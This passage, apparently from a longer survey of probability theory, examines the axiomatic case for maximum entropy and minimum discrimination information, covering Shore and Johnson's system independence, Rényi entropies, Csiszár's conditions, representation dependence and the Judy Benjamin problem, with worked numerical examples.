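The right-hand side does not involve the second system, so the left-hand side cannot depend on rₖ. The only smooth functions with this property are u(x) = A log x + B. Integrating gives f(x) = A x log x plus a multiple of x. Because the probabilities add up to one, the multiple of x contributes only a constant to the sum, leaving entropy with its sign reversed.

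### Two events that nobody has connected

Suppose two events each have probability 0.7 and nothing else is known. The probability that both happen can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. This table gives the results of five rules, all starting from equal probabilities for the four joint outcomes. The last two columns give the probability of the second event after learning whether the first happened.

| Rule | Both | Each alone | Neither | Second, if first happens | Second, if first does not |
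|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least D(u‖p) | 0.514 | 0.186 | 0.114 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Rényi entropy, α = 1/2 | 0.504 | 0.196 | 0.104 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Least squares | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Rényi entropy, α = 3 | 0.410 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

Least squares is the same as the Rényi rule with α = 2, since both minimise Σ pᵢ². Under it, someone who learns that the first event did not happen should raise the probability of the second from 0.7 to 0.83, even though no connection between the events was stated. The connection follows from Lagrange's equation. For least squares u(x) = 2x, so the difference u(pᵢrₖ) − u(pⱼrₖ) is 2rₖ(pᵢ − pⱼ). This changes with rₖ, so the product cannot be the solution. Rényi rules with α above 1 make the events tend to exclude each other, and those with α below 1 make them tend to occur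 together.

The top row shows that additivity over independent systems is not enough. Shore and Johnson note that D with its arguments reversed is also additive, as is any weighted sum of the two with positive weights. Their axiom instead concerns the method's answers, and the reversed measure fails it.

### The step in dispute

Stated informally, system independence requires only that treating two systems separately or together give the same result. Shore and Johnson's formal version requires the joint answer to be the product of the two separate answers. They argue that neither the reference distribution nor the constraints contain any information about an interaction, so one should expect a product whether or not the systems are independent. The derivation of the logarithm needs this product in its first line, which substitutes pᵢrₖ into Lagrange's equation.

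Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, and Uffink, in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), objected to this step. Uffink concluded that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that the Rényi entropies satisfy the reasonable part of the axioms too. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, give a clear account of a version of the axiom that lets them through. If one knows that the systems are independent, one should look for the joint answer only among products. For any α,

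Σ (pᵢrₖ)^α = (Σ pᵢ^α)(Σ rₖ^α)

so the best product is made up of the best p and the best r, and the two routes agree for every α. In the example, if the events are known to be independent, every rule gives 0.49.

The rules therefore differ only when whether the systems are independent is left unspecified, which is the case Shore and Johnson had in mind. Independence is not a linear constraint, so it cannot be stated within their framework. Maximum entropy gives the product distribution even when independence is not specified. Some consider this the rule's great merit, and others consider it an unwarranted assumption.

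Caticha and Giffin accept the weaker axiom and reach the logarithm another way. They suppose that one system requires one value of α and a system in a distant galaxy requires another. The two are independent, and a joint treatment with a single α is equivalent to separate treatments with that same α, so the two values must be equal. Since the distant system is also independent of every other system on Earth, all systems must share one α. Statistical mechanics succeeds with α = 1, so α is 1 everywhere. The argument assumes that a single rule governs every kind of inference, and its last step rests on the success of physics rather than on consistency.

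In a third reading, the joint search covers all distributions, and only the marginals of the joint answer must match the separate answers. This condition rules out some members of the family, although Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, attributes this reading to the original axiom and writes that it permits all of them. For two identical three-way spinners, each with a mean of 2.3, the Rényi rule with α = 3 gives outcome 2 a probability of 0.355 when each spinner is treated alone and 0.342 when they are treated together. Least squares passes this particular test. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, derive a formula for the joint distribution by carrying over the multipliers of the two separate problems, but the joint problem generally has different multipliers. The claim that every α is admissible is therefore safe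 only when the joint search is restricted to product distributions.

### Entropies for correlated systems

The dispute matters to physicists because some of them use other entropies for strongly correlated systems. Constantino Tsallis proposed one in 1988 that has the same maxima as Rényi's. In 2013 Steve Pressé and colleagues argued that such entropies introduce biases that the data do not warrant, like those in the table above. Tsallis replied in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms* (2014) that strongly correlated systems fall outside the axioms' assumptions, and Pressé and colleagues defended their position. Oikonomou and Bagci made the argument about bias again in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data* (2018), and Jizba and Korbel responded in *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019).

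Jizba and Korbel argue that the product rule goes well beyond the axiom as worded, because having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none. They call the extra requirement "strong system independence". It suits systems whose number of accessible states grows exponentially with the number of parts, such as a set of coins, where each new coin doubles the number of states. The number can grow much more slowly in strongly entangled quantum systems.

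One of their examples is a pair of quantum bits and a measurement with four possible results, worth 1, −1, 0 and 0, whose average is 0.45. For the states in question, the pair is entangled only if one of the four results has a probability above one half. Maximum entropy gives the first result a probability of 0.526 and so predicts entanglement, although unentangled states with the same average exist. The Rényi rule with α = 2 gives it 0.475 and predicts no entanglement. This counts against maximum entropy for anyone who wants to infer entanglement only when the data require it. But the constraint concerns both particles at once, so the example does not test system independence, and the wish to avoid inferring entanglement that the data don't require comes from quantum physics.

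One reply to the argument about growing numbers of states is that Shore and Johnson's axiom applies only when the reference distribution is a product. Someone who knows that certain combinations of states are inaccessible can leave them out of the reference distribution. It is then no longer a product, so the axiom does not apply.

Both sides accept that only α = 1 yields uncorrelated answers, as Jizba and Korbel reiterate in *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether such answers are desirable by default. *Generalized Maximum Entropy: When and Why You Need It* (Ferro, Pos and Somazzi, 2025) advises ecologists and economists to use an entropy other than Shannon's when strong independence fails.

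That advice leaves the choice of α open. In the two-event example, different values make the events positively or negatively correlated, and the known facts give no reason to prefer either. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (Somazzi and Garlaschelli, 2025) proposes learning α from data, and adds an axiom that a completely uniform distribution must give no information about α. Of the entropies with the same maxima, only Rényi's version satisfies this. But data that can determine α also contain information about dependence. If observations show that the two events occur together 45 per cent of the time, one can add that as a linear constraint, and maximum entropy then also gives 0.45. A single α may still be simpler than a long list of such constraints when a system has thousands of parts, but it is then a model of the correlations and can be tested like any other model.

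### Csiszár's conditions, and least squares

In 1991 Csiszár published a different set of axioms that do not depend on the disputed product. In his 2008 survey he considers distributions without zeros on at least five outcomes. A regular rule returns the reference distribution when it is feasible, keeps its answer when new constraints exclude only other distributions, and varies continuously with the constraints. A local rule satisfies a condition much like subset independence. A rule that is both regular and local minimises a sum of the form Σ fᵢ(pᵢ, qᵢ), and two more conditions narrow the choice to a single rule.

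Transitivity, one of these axioms, requires that learning one fact and then another in addition give the same result as learning both at once. The rule that minimises Σ pᵢ²/qᵢ violates it. Starting from equal probabilities, this rule is the same as least squares, so learning at once that two events each have probability 0.7 gives a probability of 0.45 that both occur. Learning the first event's probability and then adding the second's gives 0.49.

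The other condition is weak scaling, which requires two outcomes to keep their old ratio if one learns only their total probability. Ordinary least squares is transitive but breaks this condition. Given a reference distribution of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and a new total probability of 0.6 for the first two outcomes, least squares adds 0.1 to each and returns (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), whereas minimum discrimination information returns (0.15, 0.45, 0.4).

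Csiszár's transitivity condition allows only Bregman distances, and his weak scaling condition allows only sums of the form Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ). Discrimination information is the only measure in both classes. Anyone who prefers another entropy has to reject one of Csiszár's conditions, and rejecting Shore and Johnson's product condition is not enough.

When the unknowns can be any real numbers, such as the values of a signal, Csiszár replaces weak scaling, which makes little sense for negative numbers, with the requirement that the answer change accordingly when the unit changes or the zero point shifts. Least squares is then the only rule that satisfies this requirement along with regularity, locality, transitivity and equal treatment of the components. Miller and Goodman's shorter-vector rule, which sometimes gave outcomes a negative probability, is thus a good rule for unknowns of this kind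 rather than for probabilities.

Paris and Vencovská (1990) worked with degrees of belief in finitely many propositions. They showed that maximum entropy is the only method that satisfies a list of common-sense principles. One of these requires two propositions to be independent given a third if each has a known probability given the third and nothing else connects them. PROSPECTOR, the mineral exploration program, made the same assumption about separate pieces of evidence that bear on one conclusion. Paris (1998) argues in *Common sense and maximum entropy* that a single principle is enough in this narrow setting. The physicist Vesselin Dimitrov finds logical or technical flaws in Paris and Vencovská's proof and in Shore and Johnson's, and also criticises Karbelkar's and Uffink's objections while agreeing with their conclusion.

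### Accepting the axioms

An axiomatic proof shows that anyone who uses a different rule breaks at least one of the conditions, though they may be content to do so. For example, a Bayesian who considers every joint distribution of two events equally plausible, and then learns that each event has probability 0.7, will give both together a probability of 0.55, the midpoint of the possible range. Because the Bayesian thinks the events may well be connected, this answer breaks system independence, but it violates no law of probability.

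Subset independence is open to doubt too. When new information concerns only the probabilities of the groups, the axiom implies that the relative probabilities within each group stay the same, which is Jeffrey's rule. Hunter takes a counterexample from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose that 90 per cent of the coins in a drawer come from the mint and are fair, while the rest land heads two times in three. If a coin from the drawer lands heads on the next toss, the probability that it came from the mint is 0.87. Someone now learns that the physical probability of heads for this coin is 2/3. If they treat this as information about the toss alone, they raise the probability of heads to 2/3 and keep the 0.87. They end up 89 per cent sure that the coin came from the mint, even though mint coins are fair and this one is not. The natural remedy is to include the coin's bias among the outcomes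 and condition on it, but the axioms don't specify when this is needed.

Hunter believes that a supporter of the rule can answer such cases, but concludes that an axiomatic proof is only as convincing as its axioms. He also sees a danger of circularity. Someone who is already convinced of maximum entropy by the argument from least information, and accepts subset independence because maximum entropy satisfies it, cannot then use the axiom to support the rule. Csiszár points out that Shannon took a similar view of his own axioms for entropy, which he thought "in no way necessary for the theory". For Shannon, entropy was really justified by its uses, such as finding the shortest code for a message.

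## The same problem with the outcomes listed differently

The maximum entropy rule gives the distribution closest to equal probabilities that satisfies the constraints, and equal probabilities depend on how one lists the outcomes. A die has an obvious list, but many problems do not.

Suppose that a ball is red, blue or green, and that it is red or blue with probability 0.8. Entropy is greatest when red and blue share the 0.8 equally, so the rule gives red 0.4, blue 0.4 and green 0.2. If we list blue as two outcomes, light blue and dark blue, three outcomes share the 0.8 equally. Red then falls to 0.267 and blue as a whole rises to 0.533, although we have no new information about red.

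Other rules have the same problem. The constraint does not distinguish between red, light blue and dark blue, so any rule that gives a single answer and treats the listed outcomes alike must give these three equal probabilities. Least squares, the Rényi entropies and the centre of mass of the feasible set therefore also lower the probability of red to 0.267.

### Splitting the reference distribution as well

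In the identity D(p‖u) = log n − H(p), the equiprobable distribution u changes whenever n does. Splitting blue replaces a reference that gives blue 1/3 with one that gives it 1/2. Someone who wants to keep the old reference can instead divide blue's 1/3 between the two shades:

| List | Reference distribution | Red | Blue | Green | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.044 |
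| Red, light blue, dark blue, green | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.267 | 0.533 | 0.200 | 0.007 |
| Red, light blue, dark blue, green | (1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.044 |

The last row agrees with the first, and the same holds for any split. The constraint does not depend on shade, so the solution keeps the reference proportions within blue, as in Jeffrey's rule, and the problem reduces to the original one with three colours. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the reference distribution, not in D.

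Merging outcomes has the reverse effect. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) describes one person who distinguishes three outcomes and gives the first a probability of 1/3, and another who cannot tell the second from the third and gives the first 1/2. If the merged outcome has a weight of 2, the second person also gives the first outcome 1/3.

### A cube with side between 0 and 1

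Without constraints, maximum entropy reduces to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when we know no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes named the principle, though he was critical of it. Its best-known difficulties involve continuous quantities, whose possible values cannot be listed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot. If the side length is uniformly distributed, it is below half a foot with probability 0.5. The side is below half a foot exactly when the area of a face is below a quarter of a square foot, which has probability 0.25 if the area is uniformly distributed. If the volume is uniformly distributed, the probability is 0.125.

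Replacing the sum in the entropy formula by an integral does not help. For a density p(x), that gives

h(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

If the side x is uniform, its density is 1 and h is 0, the greatest value possible on this interval. The same cubes have areas a = x² with density 1/(2√a), for which h is log 2 − 1 = −0.307. In terms of area, the uniform distribution over area has the greatest h, which is 0. A small step in side at x corresponds to a step 2x times as large in area, so changing from side to area divides the density by 2x and adds the average of log(2x) to h. This average depends on the distribution, so the change can reverse the ranking of two distributions.

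In D, the same change divides both p and q by 2x, so the ratio p/q doesn't change. The discrimination information from the uniform-side distribution to the uniform-area distribution is 0.307, whether calculated in terms of side or area. Shore and Johnson's invariance axiom likewise requires the reference distribution to change coordinates.

### Jaynes's invariant measure

Jaynes objected that h was never derived from anything, since Shannon's theorem covers only discrete outcomes. He proposed starting from a discrete list and letting it become finer. Suppose that n points lie along the interval with density m(x). Neighbouring points near x are about 1/(n m(x)) apart, so each has a probability of about p(x)/(n m(x)), and the entropy is approximately

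H ≈ log n − ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

The first term grows without limit but is the same for every p. The second is −D(p‖m) if m integrates to one. Jaynes called m the invariant measure and maximised the second term. The solution is m(x) times the usual exponential, normalised, and it gives the same distribution over the cubes in any coordinates.

With no constraints, the solution is m itself, so one has to know which distribution represents ignorance about the cubes before using the rule. Hunter emphasises that maximum entropy provides no method for finding m.

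Data can make the choice of m matter less, but the effect depends on the question. If the sides have a mean of 0.6, the probability of a side below one half is 0.351 when m is uniform in side and 0.354 when it is uniform in area. Without the constraint on the mean, these probabilities were 0.5 and 0.25. The probability of a side below 0.1 still depends heavily on m, at 0.054 when m is uniform in side and 0.019 when it is uniform in area.

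### Indifference between problems

Jaynes hoped to find m from symmetry. He required that two problems with the same prior information have the same probabilities, which he described as indifference between problems instead of between events. For example, if a change of units turns a problem into an equivalent one, then m must not depend on the units. He called the set of such changes the transformation group of the problem.

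Suppose that someone knows nothing about the scale of a length x. Measured in another unit, the length is ax. The same function m must describe both versions, and it must give the same cubes the same probability, so

m(x) = a m(ax) for every a > 0

Setting x = 1 gives m(a) = m(1)/a, so m is proportional to 1/x. The probability of a range then depends only on the ratio of its ends. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows in *Indifference* (1989) how this makes the descriptions of the cubes agree. For sides between 1 and 3, the probability of a side below 2 is log 2/log 3 = 0.631. The probability of a face area below 4 is log 4/log 9, also 0.631, because squaring doubles both logarithms.

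However, this works only for ranges that exclude zero, because the integral of 1/x over sides from 0 to 1 is infinite. Jaynes replied that nobody is ignorant over an infinite range of scales, and that m only has to hold within some realistic range. The answer then depends on where the range starts. The probability of a side below one half is 0.85 if the smallest possible side is 0.01, and 0.90 if it is 0.001.

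Jaynes also applied the method to an unknown chance of success θ. He imagined a population with conflicting opinions about θ, all of whom receive the same evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the population is in total confusion, the evidence should leave the overall spread of opinion unchanged, so opinions must be spread evenly on the scale of log odds. This makes the density of θ proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The uniform density that Bayes and Laplace used then describes someone who has already seen one success and one failure.

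The method can also leave m partly undetermined. Jaynes found that when a distribution has an unknown centre and an unknown spread, and only the scale is irrelevant, m may contain any function of the centre. Sometimes two descriptions of a problem seem to call for different measures. For example, van Fraassen discusses a glass containing 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. Applying the 1/x rule to the proportion of water gives a probability of 0.267 that there is at least 5 cc of water. Applying it to the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5.

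Requiring that wine and water be treated alike would rule out 0.267, but it would not determine a single distribution. A uniform distribution over the proportion of water and the 1/x rule for the ratio both meet this requirement. Both give a probability of 0.5 for at least 5 cc of water, but for at least 8 cc they give 0.125 and 0.185. According to van Fraassen, Jaynes accepted that the ambiguity remains in this problem.

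Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if its ends are uniform on the circumference, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that the question has a definite answer. He reasoned that, because the question doesn't specify the circle's exact position, the answer must not change if the circle moves slightly relative to the lines that form the chords, and only the distribution that gives 1/2 meets this condition. He added that an experiment would most likely produce this distribution, because producing any other consistently would take more "skill".

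*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* disputes this, arguing that Jaynes's principle can yield every answer that the principle of indifference yields, because the same symmetries apply differently to different ways of choosing a chord. For example, someone who marks two random points on the rim and joins them gets 1/3 wherever the circle lies. Jaynes's argument does seem right for straws thrown from a distance, but then the word "thrown" is part of the information. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his book *Probability Theory*, Jaynes calls the translation of prior information into probabilities an "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

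### No useful rule is completely independent of the list

Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, proved that a rule whose answers never depend on how the outcomes are listed would have to give up a great deal. They define a change of representation as a translation that sends every event in one description to an event in another and preserves all logical relations between events. A rule is representation independent if its conclusions still hold after every such translation.

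A version of their argument applies to the ball. Suppose that a rule assigns the same probability α to every statement about which nothing is known. Then "the ball is red", "the ball is blue" and "the ball is red or blue" all have probability α. But a ball cannot be both red and blue, so the last probability must also be 2α, which makes α zero. "The ball is not red" would then have probability zero too, which is impossible because its probability and that of "the ball is red" must sum to 1. The rule therefore cannot assign a definite probability to such statements.

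Halpern and Koller show that if all the information consists of certainties, a representation-independent rule yields hardly more than logic does. It can yield only that an event is certain, that it is impossible, or that its probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. When the information includes probabilities, some such rules do go beyond logic, but the one Halpern and Koller construct is artificial. It turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and changes nothing else.

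They also prove that no representation-independent rule can treat unconnected propositions as independent by default. Maximum entropy does, and Shore and Johnson's derivation of the logarithm depends on this property. Anyone who wants it must therefore accept that some changes of description will change the answers.

Halpern and Koller compromise by deciding which translations should make no difference. One may want the same answer whether the language has a word for "colourful" or only the words "red", "blue" and "green", without requiring that the answer survive a translation of "red" into "sparrow". Their method chooses starting distributions that agree across the acceptable descriptions and then minimises discrimination information. If the starting distributions agree, the results agree whatever constraints one adds, as they did when blue's 1/3 was divided between its two shades. The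 method works well for someone who can say in advance which descriptions are equivalent and what the starting distribution is in one of them.

### The list as information

Some defenders of maximum entropy accept that its results depend on how the outcomes are listed, because they think the list already expresses knowledge. Grünwald points out that the symmetry of a die makes six faces the natural list, and that the problem is serious only when no list is natural. Sometimes an experiment reveals the right list. Two particles that can each be in one of two states have four arrangements if the particles can be told apart, three if they cannot, and only one if they cannot share a state. If the arrangements are equally probable, the chance that both particles are in the same state is 1/2, 2/3 or 0 respectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that photons follow the second pattern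 and electrons the third, and that nobody could have worked this out by reflection alone.

A list of outcomes can also reflect only a person's vocabulary or equipment. Halpern and Koller imagine two agents that have different sensors and have not yet observed anything. If the sensors determine the lists, the agents may assign different probabilities to the distance of the same tree, and an agent that swapped its sensors would have to change its probabilities without having observed anything. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable, and they seem right.

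In the worst-case argument, each list of outcomes describes a different lottery, and each answer is correct for its own lottery. Grünwald considers a lottery with one ticket for each listed outcome, all paying the same multiple of the stake. If the lottery sells tickets on red, blue and green that pay three times the stake, the best cautious stake on red is 0.4 of one's wealth. If it sells separate tickets on the two shades of blue and every ticket pays four times the stake, the best cautious stake on red is 0.267. Someone who staked 0.4 on red and 0.2 on each of the other three tickets in this second lottery would lose a fifth of their wealth whenever the ball was not red.

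This explains the stakes, but a person who only wants to know how probable red is has no tickets to go by. Someone who takes the whole feasible set as their belief avoids the problem, because the 0.8 constraint allows any probability of red from 0 to 0.8, however finely one divides blue.

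## The Judy Benjamin problem: learning a conditional probability

Changing the list of outcomes changes the maximum entropy answer because it changes the reference distribution. Another objection applies even when the reference distribution is fixed, and it concerns ordinary new information. Van Fraassen (1981) raised it in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, using an example from the film *Private Benjamin*, about a recruit called Judy.

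Judy and her patrol get lost during a war game. Half of the territory belongs to her own side, Blue, and half to the enemy, Red. Each half has a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area. The radio then fails. What probability should she now give to being in Blue territory?

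### The answer from minimum discrimination information

The message does not distinguish between the two Blue areas, so Blue can count as one outcome with reference probability 1/2. Write h, s and b for the new probabilities of Red Headquarters, Red Second Company and Blue. The officer's statement is h/(h + s) = 3/4, or

0.25h − 0.75s = 0

This is a linear constraint whose function equals 0.25 for Red Headquarters, −0.75 for Red Second Company and 0 for Blue. The exponential form is therefore

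h = 0.25 exp(0.25λ)/Z, s = 0.25 exp(−0.75λ)/Z, b = 0.5/Z

The constraint requires h = 3s, so exp(λ) = 3. The three numerators are then 0.329, 0.110 and 0.5, so Z = 0.939 and h = 0.351, s = 0.117 and b = 0.533. Although the officer said he didn't know which side she was on, Judy ends up more confident that she is in Blue.

To see why, let ρ be the old probability of Red and r the new one, and let d be the discrimination information of the new proportions within Red from the old ones. The quantity to minimise splits as it did for Jeffrey's rule:

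D = r log(r/ρ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − ρ)) + r d

The first two terms measure the change in the probability of Red. The last measures the change within Red, and it counts only in proportion to r. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = exp(−d) × ρ/(1 − ρ)

For Judy, d is 0.131, so the odds on Red are multiplied by exp(−0.131) = 0.877. Because d is positive whenever the new odds within Red differ from the old ones, any such change makes Blue more probable. A small cut in r from ρ reduces the last term of D in proportion to the cut, while the first two terms grow only with its square. The reduction in D is small, from 0.0654 if Judy keeps Blue at 1/2 to 0.0633 at the minimum.

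| Odds for Headquarters, if in Red | d | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.131 | 0.533 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.316 | 0.578 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.637 | 0.654 |
| Certain | 0.693 | 0.667 |

Odds of 1 to 3 raise Blue by the same amount as odds of 3 to 1.

### The case for one half

Most people think Blue should stay at 1/2, with 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 1997) mentions that van Fraassen informally surveyed audiences, who overwhelmingly gave this answer. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area was causing Judy "to indulge in wishful thinking", and that she did so more as the danger grew.

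Grove and Halpern add a more serious objection. Suppose Judy knows that the officer is about to announce uneven odds, but doesn't know what they will be. The rule will raise her probability of Blue whatever odds he announces, so it seems that she should raise it before he speaks. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities that the possible messages would produce, so it cannot be 1/2 if every message would raise it above 1/2. The argument assumes that Judy knows a message of this form is coming. If the officer might instead have said that she was certainly in Red, the fall after that message could balance the rises after the others.

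Peter Williams had argued in 1980 that minimising discrimination information is the correct general way to change one's probabilities, with Bayes' rule as a special case. In correspondence with van Fraassen, he pointed out that Bayes' rule requires the last row of the table. If Judy is certain that being in Red would mean being in the Headquarters area, she is certain that she is not in Red Second Company. Ruling out that area leaves Blue with 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. Someone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for all other odds must either break Bayes' rule here or jump from 1/2 to 2/3. Van Fraassen thought this might begin to provide the further justification that minimising discrimination information needed. In 1986 he, Hughes and Harman took as their first principle that any updating method must agree with Bayes' rule in such extreme cases, which excludes the popular answer of 1/2.

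### What the officer knew

Williams's argument depends on how the officer became certain. Suppose that Blue lies to the west and Red to the east, with both Headquarters areas in the north. If the officer has learned that the patrol is in the north, he can truthfully say that if it is in Red, it is in the Headquarters area. The probability of Blue should then stay at 1/2. If he has learned only that the patrol is not in Red Second Company, he can truthfully say the same thing, but the probability of Blue should rise to 2/3.

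The odds of 3 to 1 don't determine the new probability of Blue either. Suppose the officer started with Judy's probabilities and received some evidence about the patrol. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each area by the probability of the evidence if the patrol were in that area. Judy can infer from the message that this factor is three times as large for Red Headquarters as for Red Second Company, but not how either factor compares with the one for Blue. The table sets the factor for Blue to 1.

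| Factor for Red Headquarters | Factor for Red Second Company | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1.316 | 0.439 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

The first row fits a sighting that points to Red Headquarters in particular, and the last fits a report that nobody has seen the patrol in Red Second Company. The third row gives the minimum discrimination information answer. So 0.533 is coherent for a single message, but neither 0.533 nor 1/2 follows from the officer's words alone.

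Defenders of the rule have used this gap to support it. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that critics who expect 1/2 misapply assumptions about independence, and that an intuitive approach to the case supports maximum entropy. McCutcheon's *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019) discusses Anubav Vasudevan's reading of the rule as a kind of charity, in which Judy assumes that her informant has left out nothing relevant. It examines the example that led Vasudevan to this view and a new one that supports a rival rule. Judy may have reason to doubt that the officer left out nothing relevant, since his message broke off in the middle.

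### Other measures of distance

The rival rule minimises discrimination information with its arguments reversed, from the old distribution to the new one. The sum splits as before, but the change within Red is now weighted by ρ, the old probability of Red. Lowering r does not reduce this term, so Blue stays at exactly 1/2. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011) argues that Jeffrey's rule solves the case and that a particular distance function underlies this solution. If Judy takes the message to leave Blue at 1/2, Jeffrey's rule gives the remaining probabilities. The paper also considers distances that reflect how firmly someone holds each belief.

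The reversed measure fails Shore and Johnson's axiom of system independence. It is also infinite whenever the new information rules out an outcome, so it can reproduce Bayes' rule only as a limit.

Other measures give different probabilities for Blue. The Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, gives 0.517, and least squares over the four areas gives 0.556. In a 2009 talk, Douven and Romeijn objected that the distance rules then under discussion each changed the probability of Red by a different amount, and that there were no principled grounds for choosing between them. Axioms such as Csiszár's are meant to supply such grounds, but someone who finds 0.533 absurd can treat the case as evidence against the axioms.

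### Treating the message as an event

Grove and Halpern think that Judy should enlarge the set of outcomes to include what the officer might say and then apply Bayes' rule, rather than use a distance. The larger set matters in an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), where someone sees the throw of a fair die and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", choosing at random when both are true. Conditioning on the first set as if it were an ordinary event gives each of its faces probability 1/4. But a 1 or 2 always leads to this announcement and a 3 or 4 does so only half the time, so 1 and 2 have probability 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 have 1/6 each. No other way of choosing would make 1/4 correct for both announcements, because a 3 would always have to lead to both.

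Grove and Halpern therefore read the officer's message as a true report of his own beliefs. He has some probabilities for the four areas, which Judy doesn't know, and she considers all such sets of four numbers equally plausible. They assume that he always announces his odds for the two Red areas and nothing else. Under this prior, the chance that his probability for Headquarters given Red is below q and his probability for Blue is below p is

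q × (3 − 2p)p²

This is a product of one factor for each quantity, so the quantities are independent, and Judy learns nothing about his probability for Blue from the odds. She trusts him, so her own probability for Blue is her expected value of his, which is 1/2 before and after the message.

The result holds for every q, including q = 1. Grove and Halpern answer Williams by distinguishing two messages. "I am almost sure that you would be in the Headquarters area" is a fact about the officer, while "you are not in Red Second Company" is a fact about Judy, and only the second requires her to update to 2/3.

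They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their assumptions. The uniform prior over the officer's beliefs depends on how one describes those beliefs, as it did for the cubes, and a different set of possible messages could change the conclusion. They advise asking where a piece of information came from before updating on it, and they doubt that any mechanical rule can replace this step. This seems right, though it helps less when nobody knows where the information came from. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes rules for updating when we don't know how the message was chosen.

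In *Updating Probabilities* (not the Caticha and Giffin paper of the same name), Grünwald and Halpern (2003) study when minimum discrimination information agrees with Bayes' rule in the larger set. They consider two possible messages that each state the probabilities of the same two overlapping events. They prove that minimum discrimination information cannot agree with Bayes' rule for both messages unless, for each message, updating on one of the stated probabilities already gives the other its stated value.

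For example, suppose a patient has each of two signs independently with probability 1/2. One possible report raises both probabilities to 0.7, the other lowers both to 0.3, and the two reports are equally probable. The rule keeps the signs independent, so the probability that both are present is 0.49 after the higher report and 0.09 after the lower one. These average 0.29, but the probability beforehand was 0.25.

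The theorem covers only pairs of messages, and the difficulty can disappear when there are more than two. If the two signs are tested separately and each test can come out either way, there are four possible reports, which give probabilities of 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09 that both signs are present. These average 0.25, and the rule is right for all four. In Judy's case, adding messages of the same form cannot remove the difficulty, because each one either raises the probability of Blue or leaves it unchanged.

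Grünwald and Halpern also accept that the two rules nearly agree where the conditional limit theorem applies. For example, suppose a thousand soldiers land at random in the four areas, and we learn from a true report that exactly three quarters of those in Red are in the Headquarters area. Such an uneven split is improbable, but less so if fewer soldiers are in Red. The most probable number in Red is therefore about 467, and a soldier picked at random is in Blue with probability 0.533. The increase in the probability of Blue looks absurd for Judy but is correct here, because the report describes the results of many random landings, whereas the officer was giving an opinion about one patrol.

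### Certainty about a constraint not yet learned

Ten years before van Fraassen's paper, Friedman and Shimony (1971) had found a more general form of the same trouble, in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory*. Take three outcomes, 1, 2 and 3, with equal probabilities. When someone learns the mean, the maximum entropy rule makes each probability x times the one before it, so

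p₂ = 1/(1/x + 1 + x)

Since x + 1/x is at least 2, p₂ is never above 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when x is 1 and the mean is 2. Someone who expects to learn the mean and intends to use the rule thus knows that the probability of outcome 2 can fall but cannot rise. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, concludes that, for a Bayesian, the initial probability must then be too high. The only exception is when the person is certain beforehand that the mean will be 2.

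This argument needs an outcome whose value equals the plain average, and an ordinary die has no face with 3.5 spots. *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) removed this restriction. If someone expects to learn the mean of the die, their probabilities for the possible means are also probabilities for the possible multipliers λ. Averaged over these, exp(λk)/Z(λ) must equal 1/6 for every face k. As a function of k, an average of exponentials curves upwards everywhere unless λ is certain to be zero. Such a curve can take the same value at most twice, but this one must equal 1/6 at all six faces. So the person must be certain that λ is zero and the mean is 3.5.

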